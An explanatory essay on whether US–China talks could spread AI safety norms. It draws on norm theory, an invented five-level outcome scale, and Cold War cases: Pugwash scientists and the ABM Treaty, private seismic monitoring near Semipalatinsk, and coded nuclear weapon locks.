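# Can dialogue bring AI safety norms to a rival state? The historical evidence and the US–China talks

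## What exporting a safety norm means and how to tell whether it worked

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It includes technical research and the rules and habits of the companies and governments that build and use these systems. The United States and China lead the world in building advanced AI, and a failure in either country could hurt people in both. Some officials, scientists and philanthropic foundations therefore want the two countries to talk, and many of them hope the talks will lead the other side to adopt safety practices it does not yet follow. Governments and scientists tried something similar with nuclear weapons, biological research and naval forces during the Cold War and after, with mixed results.

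In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). People who favour such talks expect very different things from them. Before the summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement close to impossible (ABC News, 2026, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*). Sacks thought the two presidents needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would create political space for more. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wants China to cooperate in slowing AI development worldwide and Washington to keep the chip restrictions that hold China back. China's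 foreign ministry responded to an essay by Amodei by complaining of "fearmongering". After the summit, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) observed that neither government had agreed to slow anything down.

Before the summit, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) set a more modest standard in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. By her standard, talks succeed if each side sees enough of the other's fears and safeguards that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. A dialogue could meet that standard and fail Amodei's completely. People who disagree about whether talks "work" are therefore partly disagreeing about what talks are for, and a few definitions help separate the two questions.

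### Norms, practices and tracks

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account in political science, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. It separates whether a norm exists from whether actors obey it. Its example is the land mine. In the 1990s the United States kept using mines in South Korea, but its officials felt obliged to justify this because there was a norm against mines.

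A practice is what a state, laboratory or company actually does. A norm can exist without a matching practice, and a practice without a norm. A company may test its products because its lawyers insist, even though nobody expects companies in its industry to do so. A government may endorse a principle abroad and change nothing at home. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The two leaders may have strengthened a norm, but outsiders have no practice to observe yet.

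Engagement means sustained contact with a rival through talks, exchanges, assistance or trade. Diplomats sort the talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 is between officials, such as the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on. In Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 involves only outside experts. In Brookings' 2026 podcast episode *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security.

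Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) explain in *International AI safety dialogues* that the outside experts in Track 2 talks can have close professional contacts in government, as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. They also expect participants from Chinese institutions to be closer to their government, on average, than the American participants are to theirs. Such participants may be less free in what they can say, but they may also be better placed to take an idea to someone who can act on it.

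### Which AI safety norms are at issue

An AI safety norm is an expectation about the safe building or use of AI. Five of them matter most for US–China talks:

- Testing for dangerous abilities before release. A company checks whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and holds the model back if it could.
- Published risk frameworks. A company states in advance which abilities it would consider too dangerous, and what it would do on finding one.
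- Incident reporting. A government that finds an AI system breaking into power grids warns other governments whose grids are exposed. American and Chinese officials discussed a notification system of this kind, for incidents that threaten national security, shortly before the September summit, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).
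- Human control of nuclear launch. A person, and never a computer program, decides whether to fire.
- Limits on releasing model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot call the copies back. A company might therefore publish weights only after tests have turned up no serious danger.

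These norms would have to spread in different ways. A company can test its models or publish a framework by itself, even when its government holds back. For instance, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, although China did not join the governments' statement, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Incident reporting between governments needs a partner. Only governments can promise human control of nuclear launch, and a foreign observer can hardly check the promise. Limits on releasing model weights would cost the two countries' companies very different amounts, because China seeks wide adoption of cheap, open models, while most of the leading American models stay closed, according to ABC News.

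The word "export" also implies that one country has the norm and the other lacks it. That may be wrong about China, where the state regulates AI closely even though many people find warnings of runaway AI remote and Western (The Straits Times, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, 2026).

### Five levels of outcome

"Success" can mean anything from a better-informed visitor to a treaty with inspectors, so it helps to divide it into levels. An invented example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose that laboratories in country A have a practice called the sealed week, in which they run every new model for seven days on computers with no connection to the outside world while staff watch for dangerous behaviour. Laboratories in country B, a rival, have no such practice, and scientists from A begin meeting scientists from B.

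| Outcome level | What has happened | With the sealed week |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge of the other side's practice | One side learns what the other does and why | B's engineers know how A's laboratories run a sealed week and what problems it has caught |
| 2. Shared terms | Both sides mean the same thing by the same words | A and B agree on what "sealed" means and which behaviour counts as a failure |
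| 3. Unilateral adoption | The rival changes its practice without promising anything | B's largest laboratory starts running sealed weeks |
| 4. Mutual pledge | Both sides promise to follow the practice | Both governments announce that their laboratories will run sealed weeks |
| 5. Verified obligation | Both sides accept a duty and a means of checking it | A treaty requires sealed weeks, and each side's inspectors may examine the other's records |

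The scale measures how far two rivals have bound themselves to each other, not how much safer anyone is. A laboratory that quietly adopts the sealed week at level 3 may prevent an accident, while a pledge at level 4 may prevent nothing if no laboratory acts on it. A case also doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. For example, leaders can sign a pledge before their experts have agreed on what the words mean.

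Much of what Americans hope to get from the current talks lies at the bottom of the scale. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials value the talks for insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight is worth having and helps American officials plan. But exporting a norm requires the side that lacks it to learn, and what Washington learns about China brings no Chinese laboratory closer to adopting one.

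Agreeing on shared terms can be harder than it looks. The White House said in September that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but in the official texts printed side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI". The two sides may be closer on substance. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including regulations, corporate white papers and the papers companies publish with new models. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on some points, such as the need for AI systems to be transparent to users. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which supplied many of the American passages. They also classified the texts through discussion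 among themselves, without formally measuring how consistently different readers classified the same text. And a comparison of documents can show that two countries describe a danger in similar words, which is level 2, but not what their laboratories do about it.

### How contact could move a rival up the scale

Contact with a rival might spread a safety norm in several ways. In expert persuasion, specialists on one side convince their counterparts, who then argue for the practice at home. In technology transfer, one side gives the other equipment, software or know-how that makes the practice possible or cheaper. With incentives, a government ties a reward or penalty to a change in the other's behaviour, which diplomats call conditionality. Through commerce, companies adopt a practice because foreign customers, investors or trade rules require it. Rivals can also agree on rules for how their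 forces behave in dangerous encounters, which each side has reason to keep as long as the other does.

Finnemore and Sikkink offer the best-known theory of what happens when persuasion succeeds. A norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people who care about a cause and try to convince governments one by one. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point, rarely before about a third of all countries have adopted it. It then spreads quickly, because the remaining governments want to belong, to look legitimate and to think well of themselves. Eventually people stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage followed this course. The campaign began at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, often with no domestic movement pressing for it.

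Most of those mechanisms require many participating states, which a contest between two powers lacks. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. The United States and China are both critical to rules about the most capable AI models, and signatures from a hundred other countries would not make up for the absence of either. The parallel is imperfect, since the land-mine ban spread widely even after the United States refused to sign. But that ban had many other producers and users to win over, while only two powers lead in AI.

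That leaves the early, slow stage of the theory, when advocates can rarely coerce a powerful state and have to persuade it. Foreign advocates seldom manage this alone. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people with a minority view at home often use international norms to strengthen their case in domestic arguments, which suggests that contact will achieve most where such people already exist and have some access to power. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest, in passing and without testing it, that Track 2 diplomacy may work indirectly, because people who meet often to solve technical problems get used to trusting each other, and this gradually changes what they want.

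### Did the contact cause the change?

Suppose that two years after the meetings begin, B's largest laboratory starts running sealed weeks. The scientists from A deserve credit only if practice really changed, it would not have changed anyway, and the contact supplied something that had been missing.

Someone has to check whether a laboratory runs a safety test on every model or only on the ones it shows to visitors, because speeches and signatures do not show whether practice changed.

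The second point, whether the talks caused the change, is harder to establish. B's laboratory might have tightened its procedures anyway because a model caused an accident, B's regulator demanded it, or an engineer read about the method in a published paper. The counterfactual effect of the talks is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, and it can be much smaller than the change itself. If the laboratory had a 60 percent chance of adopting the sealed week without the talks and a 75 percent chance with them, the talks added 15 percentage points, whether or not the laboratory went on to adopt it. Sometimes talks only bring forward by a few years a change that was coming anyway, but that could still matter a great deal because AI develops so quickly.

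As for what was missing, a laboratory may skip the sealed week because nobody there has heard of it, because its managers doubt that it catches anything, because it lacks the equipment, or because a week's delay would lose it customers. A seminar helps with ignorance and may help with doubt. It does nothing for a manager who understands the sealed week but fears losing the market, though an incentive or a rule that binds competitors might. A practical advantage of this part of the test is that organisers can apply it before they arrange a seminar.

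Historians usually tackle these problems by process tracing, which means following a decision through the records step by step to see who learned an argument, from whom, and whom they told next. If B's test also lasts exactly seven days and shares a peculiar rule with A's, independent invention is unlikely. But B's engineers could have copied the rule from a published paper without meeting anyone. A comparison with laboratories in B that sent nobody to the meetings would help to show whether the meetings or the paper spread the rule.

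Safety dialogues can also do harm. Guest and colleagues warn that they might spread insights about how to build more powerful systems, or leave participants more excited about AI's benefits than worried about its risks. Participants might also appear to have consorted with an adversary, which would weaken the people who care most about safety.

### Why talks are hard to evaluate

Governments tend to allow talks when relations are improving, and better relations also make agreements easier to reach. Talks and agreements would therefore appear together in the historical record even if the talks did nothing. The bias can also run the other way when a crisis frightens governments into talking, because talks then coincide with danger. Researchers can't remove these biases by randomly assigning rival powers to talk or not.

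The records are also poor. Governments keep the advice their leaders receive secret for decades, and some never open the archives. Guest and colleagues sensibly recommend that organisers keep who said what confidential so that people speak more freely, but this also deprives later evaluators of evidence they need. Evaluators must often rely on the memories of participants, who have an incentive to believe that their meetings mattered.

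The choice of cases can also mislead. Scholars have written at length about the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War, but historians seldom study dialogues that led nowhere. Anyone who judges dialogue by its famous successes will overrate ordinary dialogues. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means picking cases because of how they turned out. A well-documented success can still show how influence travelled from one person to another and how large the effect of a dialogue can be, but it can't show how often dialogues succeed.

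For a government or foundation deciding whether to pay for talks, how often they succeed may matter less than it seems, because a few large successes may account for most of the value. For example, a funder might pay for twenty dialogues at $1 million each, of which nineteen change nothing and one raises the chance of an agreement by 10 percentage points. If the agreement would prevent $1 billion in damage, the expected gain is $100 million for $20 million spent, even though 95 percent of the dialogues failed. But if the successful dialogue raised the chance by only one point, the expected gain falls to $10 million and the whole programme loses money. The assessment of all twenty therefore depends on an estimate of how likely the agreement would have been without that one dialogue.

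## Persuading the other side's experts: Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which brought American and Soviet scientists together from 1957, are the best-known attempt to change a rival state's policy by persuading its experts. Their most important case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. American scientists had been arguing for such a limit to sceptical Soviet colleagues since 1964. If they succeeded, their discussions helped bring an unfamiliar idea about safety into a binding treaty between enemies. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case that they did in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), drawing on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers.

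### Who met at Pugwash

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than expected and showered radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto urging scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*).

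The Pugwash organisers invited scientists as individuals. Participants talked in private and published only a statement of findings and recommendations. Attendance had reached 175 by the 1962 conference in London. Many participants knew officials at home and passed on what they had heard, so a government could learn of an idea before anyone had formally proposed it.

These were mostly Track 2 talks, but some participants on both sides had ties to their governments. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) reports that American participants at times kept in close touch with the White House, which raised their standing with foreign colleagues. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) finds that the Soviet delegation of 1957 consisted of three scientists and a translator who was also watching the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

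### The case against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile shoots down an incoming nuclear warhead. Around 1960, a number of American scientists and strategists came to believe that using these missiles to defend cities would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side builds a defence that can stop 200 of them. The other side's simplest and cheapest reply is to build 200 more warheads. The first side can then enlarge its defence, and the other can reply again. Both end up with more weapons and no more protection than they had at the start. Strategists call this a problem of arms-race stability.

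Suppose both sides have such a defence and a crisis breaks out. A country that waits for the attack gets little from its defence, because 800 of the 1,000 warheads still come through. But a country that strikes first might destroy 800 of its enemy's warheads on the ground, and its defence could then stop the 200 that the enemy fired in return. Each government can see that striking first might save it, and knows that the other can see this too, which is a further reason not to wait. Without defences, the 200 surviving warheads would all arrive and neither side would gain by starting the war, a condition strategists call crisis stability.

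According to this argument, a government should deliberately leave its own people exposed to attack so that its enemy stays confident of being able to retaliate. Many people thought this perverse when they first heard it. Most senior American officers found such theories "quite odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992).

### An American idea

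Adler traces the argument to an epistemic community, which he defines as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. The American arms controllers were physicists, economists and strategists from several factions that disagreed about much else. They worked out a theory of arms control, the American government chose it as its basis for negotiating, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. Other scholars had concentrated on communities that crossed borders from the beginning, but Adler insists that this one started inside a single country.

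Pugwash itself probably does not meet the definition. Kraft and colleagues think it was more like an international organisation whose members had similar training and values than a community with a common set of beliefs. Kraft and Sachse (2020) note in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that Adler called it a "switchboard" because people made and maintained connections through it. They also cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who credits the conferences with generating new ideas, especially for the test-ban treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. There is no sign that the conferences generated new ideas on missile defence. The Americans arrived with their argument already formed and set out to convince the Soviets of it.

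The American origin is the best-documented part of the story, because the scientists published so much. A special issue of the journal *Daedalus* on arms control appeared in 1960, and the enlarged edition that followed sold all 20,000 copies. Yet the scientists had not won the argument at home. In the late 1960s Washington planned a missile defence called Sentinel, with seventeen sites, and then replaced it with another called Safeguard. The strategist Herman Kahn complained that about nine in ten of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed such systems. The Americans at Pugwash were therefore promoting abroad a norm that their own government had yet to accept, while also lobbying for it at home.

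### How Soviet scientists changed their minds

In 1963, Pugwash participants discussed an American safety idea, the coded locks on nuclear weapons known as permissive action links. In January 1964, two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented another, in a paper on missile defence and the arms race, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The Soviet side was not receptive to the paper. Soviet military planners at the time wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so the danger of rewarding a first strike would have meant little to them. The Soviet scientists did not necessarily share the planners' view, but they had little reason to be familiar with the American one. Evangelista and colleagues note that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

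The clearest evidence that this worked concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led the Soviet Pugwash group. Accounts of his views vary, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. In between, he talked informally with American scientists, and two Americans who met him before and after credited those talks with the change. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, names a second convert, Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet nuclear fusion programme.

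That is strong evidence by the standards of this subject, because someone recorded one person's view before and after the contact. But the witnesses were Americans, who had reason to think their side's arguments had succeeded. Very few records exist of what the other Soviet participants believed, so the claim that they also changed their minds is inferred from the fact that their leader did.

The Soviet scientists may not have needed the meetings. They could read American journals, and Soviet analysts wrote about American debates. Evangelista found Soviet citizens who turned against missile defence through such reading and their own reflection, without going to Pugwash, but he suspects that they were unusually independent thinkers. Conversation also had advantages over reading. American articles explained why missile defence was bad for the United States, whereas an American at a meeting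 could explain why it was bad for the Soviet Union. A Soviet scientist who had known him for years could judge whether he meant it. If the Soviet scientist objected, the American could come back later with a better answer.

Frequent small meetings seem to have mattered more than the Pugwash conferences themselves. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, for example, was a Pugwash offshoot that began in 1965 and met for ten years. But the small meetings depended on acquaintances that the conferences had made possible. Before 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere to discuss nuclear policy with each other, so it is hard to say where else they would have had these conversations.

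### What reached the Kremlin

A handful of people decided Soviet policy on missile defence, among them the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of a commission on arms control. The Pugwash scientists and their superiors in the Academy of Sciences had personal and professional links to this group. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, stresses that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access. In the United States, by contrast, scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention.

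Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were paying attention. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the political leadership noticed the dispute. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the study group that December. When the government later came to support limits, it defended them with the same strategic argument the scientists had been making, in public and in private talks with Americans.

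None of this shows that a scientist changed a leader's mind. Hardly any record survives of a Pugwash participant making the case to Brezhnev or Kosygin. The lack of records proves little about a government as secretive as the Soviet one, but it leaves the claim of influence resting on access, timing and similar wording. The similar wording is ambiguous, because a government that wanted a deal for its own reasons might well have used American arguments when talking to Americans. The evidence that scientists influenced Soviet leaders is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Soviet scientists changed their own views. Kubbig (1998) similarly finds that Pugwash was historically significant as a forum for communication but also limited.

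In September 1972 Millionshchikov made a much bolder claim in a draft report on Pugwash's first fifteen years, written for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements: the test-ban treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and the accompanying limits on offensive missiles. Evangelista quotes his view that Pugwash mattered because "a dialogue takes place there between people who know the problems well" and who could unofficially inform the relevant government bodies.

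That list includes most of the major arms control agreements of the period. As Evangelista and colleagues point out, Millionshchikov was arguing for continued state support, so he had an interest in crediting Pugwash with them. The document is therefore poor evidence that Pugwash caused six agreements, but better evidence of how the channel worked. Millionshchikov led the Soviet group, and he expected his superiors to value Pugwash because it brought informed foreign opinion to the people who made policy.

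### Would Moscow have signed anyway?

The treaty that Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon signed in 1972 allowed each country two missile-defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. Two years later they cut this to one site each. Each side could watch the other's construction by satellite, so the case reached the top of the five-level scale, a verified obligation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

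Soviet leaders had several reasons to sign that were unrelated to Pugwash. The first Soviet systems had disappointed their builders, and internal assessments were pessimistic. If leaders had concluded that missile defence would not work, a ban meant giving up almost nothing. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms agreement with the United States. Adler lists further motives, including the American lead in technology, the wish to make nuclear parity official, better relations with the West and savings that could go to the civilian economy. Soviet leaders could also have heard the strategic argument from American officials, who made it before and during the negotiations.

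Evangelista replies that none of these considerations was decisive. He believes that Soviet leaders were still receiving optimistic advice about missile defence. Leaders who thought they could build a defence, and saw no danger in having one, would hardly have given it up just to sign a treaty. They needed a reason to think that missile defence itself was a bad idea. An American negotiator might have persuaded them, but they had more grounds to suspect his motives than those of their own Academy of Sciences.

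The dispute therefore depends on what Soviet leaders believed about missile defence around 1970. If they had given up on it, they would probably have signed the treaty regardless of what the scientists told them. If they still had hopes for it, the scientists may have been crucial. The surviving evidence does not clearly favour either account, so it is reasonable to treat them as equally likely.

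Some illustrative numbers show how much Pugwash might have mattered. I assume that leaders who had given up on missile defence would certainly have signed even without the scientists' arguments, and that leaders who still believed in it would have had only a 20 percent chance of signing without them. Giving the two accounts equal weight, the chance of a treaty without the arguments is 60 percent, so the arguments added 40 percentage points. Not all of that was necessarily due to Pugwash, because Soviet scientists might have reached the same view by reading. If the chance of this was one in four, Pugwash added three quarters of the 40 points, or 30.

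Under less generous assumptions, where believing leaders had a 60 percent chance of signing anyway and Soviet scientists had an even chance of reaching the argument without Pugwash, the contribution falls to 10 percentage points. Nobody can measure these inputs, and a reader may reasonably prefer others. Even the generous figures leave a 70 percent chance of a treaty without Pugwash. But a contribution of 10 points is still a great deal for an organisation that ran on what Joseph Rotblat, its long-serving secretary general, called a "shoestring" budget.

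The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stopped little that was already under way, because neither country was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack in 1972. The Soviet warhead stockpile also kept growing fast after that year, although limiting defences was supposed to remove one reason to build more. The treaty's larger benefit was probably political. It was part of the first arms control agreement between the two superpowers alone, and later negotiators built on it.

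Pugwash's influence and the treaty's benefit are both uncertain, and both depend on what Soviet leaders already thought of missile defence. If they had already lost faith in it, Pugwash did little and the treaty prevented little. If they still believed in it, Pugwash may have been decisive, and the treaty prevented an expensive programme that could have provoked an American response. Multiplying Pugwash's average effect by the treaty's average benefit therefore underestimates the expected value of the meetings.

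### The propaganda charge

Critics on both sides thought the other side was using Pugwash. A US Senate subcommittee published a hostile staff analysis in 1961, and American opponents called the organisation a communist front. Soviet hard-liners thought it served Western imperialism.

The archives show that the American critics were largely right about what Moscow intended. Lüscher found that the Communist Party leadership approved the Soviet delegates and gave them instructions. In August 1957, a month after the first conference, the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko proposed using the scientists' movement to reinforce Soviet demands for disarmament. The party's Central Committee ordered a press campaign and a large conference in Moscow. Officials soon collected 198 scientists' signatures for a statement backing the latest Soviet proposal, which was to halt nuclear tests without requiring inspections.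 In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the opening speaker said he was happy that the government held the same view as its scientists.

Eaton made the problem worse by befriending the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, siding with him in public and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, as Sachse (2020) describes in *Patronage Impossible*. The Western scientists cut ties with him because they feared for their neutrality, even though he had paid for several of their conferences.

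But delegates sent to make propaganda can still come home with new opinions. Lüscher writes that the Soviet scientists had at least two loyalties, to the party and to their foreign colleagues, and took care to satisfy both. Their reports to Moscow mentioned fierce political arguments, which showed that they had conceded nothing, and praised the common language of science, which gave officials a reason to let them go again. By the mid-1960s the party had less control over the delegation, as the open disagreement of 1967 shows.

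Surveillance may even have helped the American argument spread, because a government that reads reports on what foreigners tell its scientists learns what those foreigners think.

State control limited what the meetings could do. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026) treats the letters as an insider's critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of the dialogue. The second letter never reached the anniversary meeting in Canada that he wrote it for. Pugwash could carry arguments that the Soviet state was willing to consider, but it was a poor channel for those the state wanted to suppress. The historian Gordon Barrett has shown that China also managed its Pugwash delegation closely to serve state interests.

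### American instruments on Soviet soil

Scientists had a second success in the 1980s, and the evidence that they had access to top leaders is much better in this case. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defence in space that critics called Star Wars. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and another vice president of the Soviet Academy, responded by organising a committee of Soviet scientists to work with American colleagues. The committee asked in an open letter whether American scientists still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, chaired by the physicist Frank von Hippel, answered that they did and that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. Visits in both directions followed. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), three of the physicists involved, describe these events in *How Soviet and US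 scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

The Soviet committee advised against copying Reagan's plan and recommended cheaper ways to defeat it. Americans also advised the Soviets on how to influence Washington. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, told his hosts to stop insisting that Star Wars ruled out disarmament and to argue instead that "if both sides go ahead with disarmament, there can be no Star Wars". Evangelista quotes Stone's reasoning that Congress would lose interest in a shield once the number of missiles was falling.

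By then Velikhov had unusually direct access to the Soviet leadership. He had accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising politician, on a trip to Britain in December 1984, and he became a close adviser. Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. His first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August that year without waiting for the United States, and he kept the moratorium going through 1986. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, summarises Evangelista's view that the idea owed something to scientists and campaigners who had been making the case to Soviet leaders, and did not come from the defence or foreign ministries.

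Reagan did not join the moratorium. Verification was an old obstacle to any test ban. American opponents claimed that the Soviets could muffle an underground explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern, and the Soviet government had long feared that foreign inspectors would spy. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov suggested that scientists set up their own monitoring system, and von Hippel offered to look for Western partners. At a workshop in Moscow the following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed seismic stations around the test sites of both countries. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement.

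American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. They chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because small explosions are easier to detect at those frequencies. In 1979 a Norwegian array had used them to detect a half-kiloton Soviet test while waves from a distant earthquake masked it at lower frequencies. The American and Soviet teams also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried the signal. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

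The political effect was greatest in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate agreed six years later, and a moratorium became law in October 1992. The law also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. The resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has observed it since 1998, according to von Hippel and colleagues. The scientists had helped the Soviet Union change its practice unilaterally, which gave American advocates of a test ban a new argument.

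This account comes from participants, who have reason to value what they did, though they do not claim sole credit. Their strongest claim is about the seismic stations. The American government had no interest in a moratorium and was not trying to verify one, so it is hard to see who other than the private scientists would have put American instruments near Semipalatinsk in 1986. It is much harder to tell how much foreign scientists contributed to the moratorium itself, because Gorbachev plainly wanted disarmament for reasons of his own.

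Velikhov later used visits in the same way. In 1987 he took American members of Congress to a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. The visitors concluded that the radar was built for early warning and could not have guided a missile defence, but it was in the wrong place. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the station down. Von Hippel and colleagues concluded that demonstrations and visits get far more attention from governments and the public than papers do.

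### When persuasion works

In both cases the foreign scientists talked to people who had access to the Soviet leadership. Millionshchikov and Velikhov were vice presidents of the Academy of Sciences, and Velikhov advised Gorbachev personally. The same conversations with lower-ranking Soviet scientists would probably have persuaded some of them without changing policy.

The leaders were also already looking for something like what the scientists proposed. Brezhnev wanted an agreement, and Gorbachev wanted disarmament and openness. The scientists supplied a reason, a design or a demonstration when the leaders could use it. Neither case shows that experts can persuade a government that firmly opposes an idea. The long wait between 1964 and 1972 suggests that advocates may need to have their argument ready years before the opportunity comes.

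Repeated contact mattered because the argument was hard to accept and the people making it came from an enemy country. An annual conference with changing participants would have given the Americans few chances to answer objections. It also helped that the Americans argued that a limit on both sides would make the Soviet Union safer, because a Soviet scientist could repeat that argument at home without advocating for American interests.

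Evangelista lists the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and disputes over human rights among the outside events that made cooperation harder. He adds that rough nuclear parity gave both governments a reason to accept limits, and that the cost of the arms race burdened the Soviet Union in particular.

Evangelista doubts that all of this carries over to China, and his doubts apply to the dialogues that AI scientists have modelled on Pugwash. The Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, while China's has been growing relative to America's. Soviet and American scientists seldom met, which made each meeting valuable, whereas Chinese and American researchers have had many other contacts. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow scientific advice that the rest of the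 security establishment opposed.

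## Handing over safety technology: nuclear locks and laboratory exchanges

The American scientists at Pugwash had only an argument to offer, but sometimes a rival already accepts the argument and lacks the technology. The United States repeatedly had to decide whether to share one such technology, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. American officials described the lock to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but later refused to help China or Pakistan with it. They did, however, discuss nuclear warhead safety with Russia for years in the 1990s.

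### Why a state might want its enemy to have locks

The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Around 1960, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed an electromechanical version with a four-digit code. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later models lock up after a few wrong guesses. The most advanced have twelve-digit codes and disable the weapon if the guessing continues. Designers bury parts of a modern lock deep inside the warhead so that a thief can't simply wire around it.

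President John F. Kennedy wanted the locks mainly because of US allies. The United States kept nuclear weapons in several NATO countries, and officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. In June 1962 Kennedy signed the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buy locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. The order did not cover other weapons, such as long-range missiles in the United States.

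A lock on a Soviet weapon also protects Americans. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could destroy an American city, and the president would have very little time to determine whether Moscow had ordered the launch. Locks on American weapons can't prevent this. Sharing locks would give the Soviet Union little it could use against the United States, because a lock doesn't increase a weapon's range, accuracy or explosive power.

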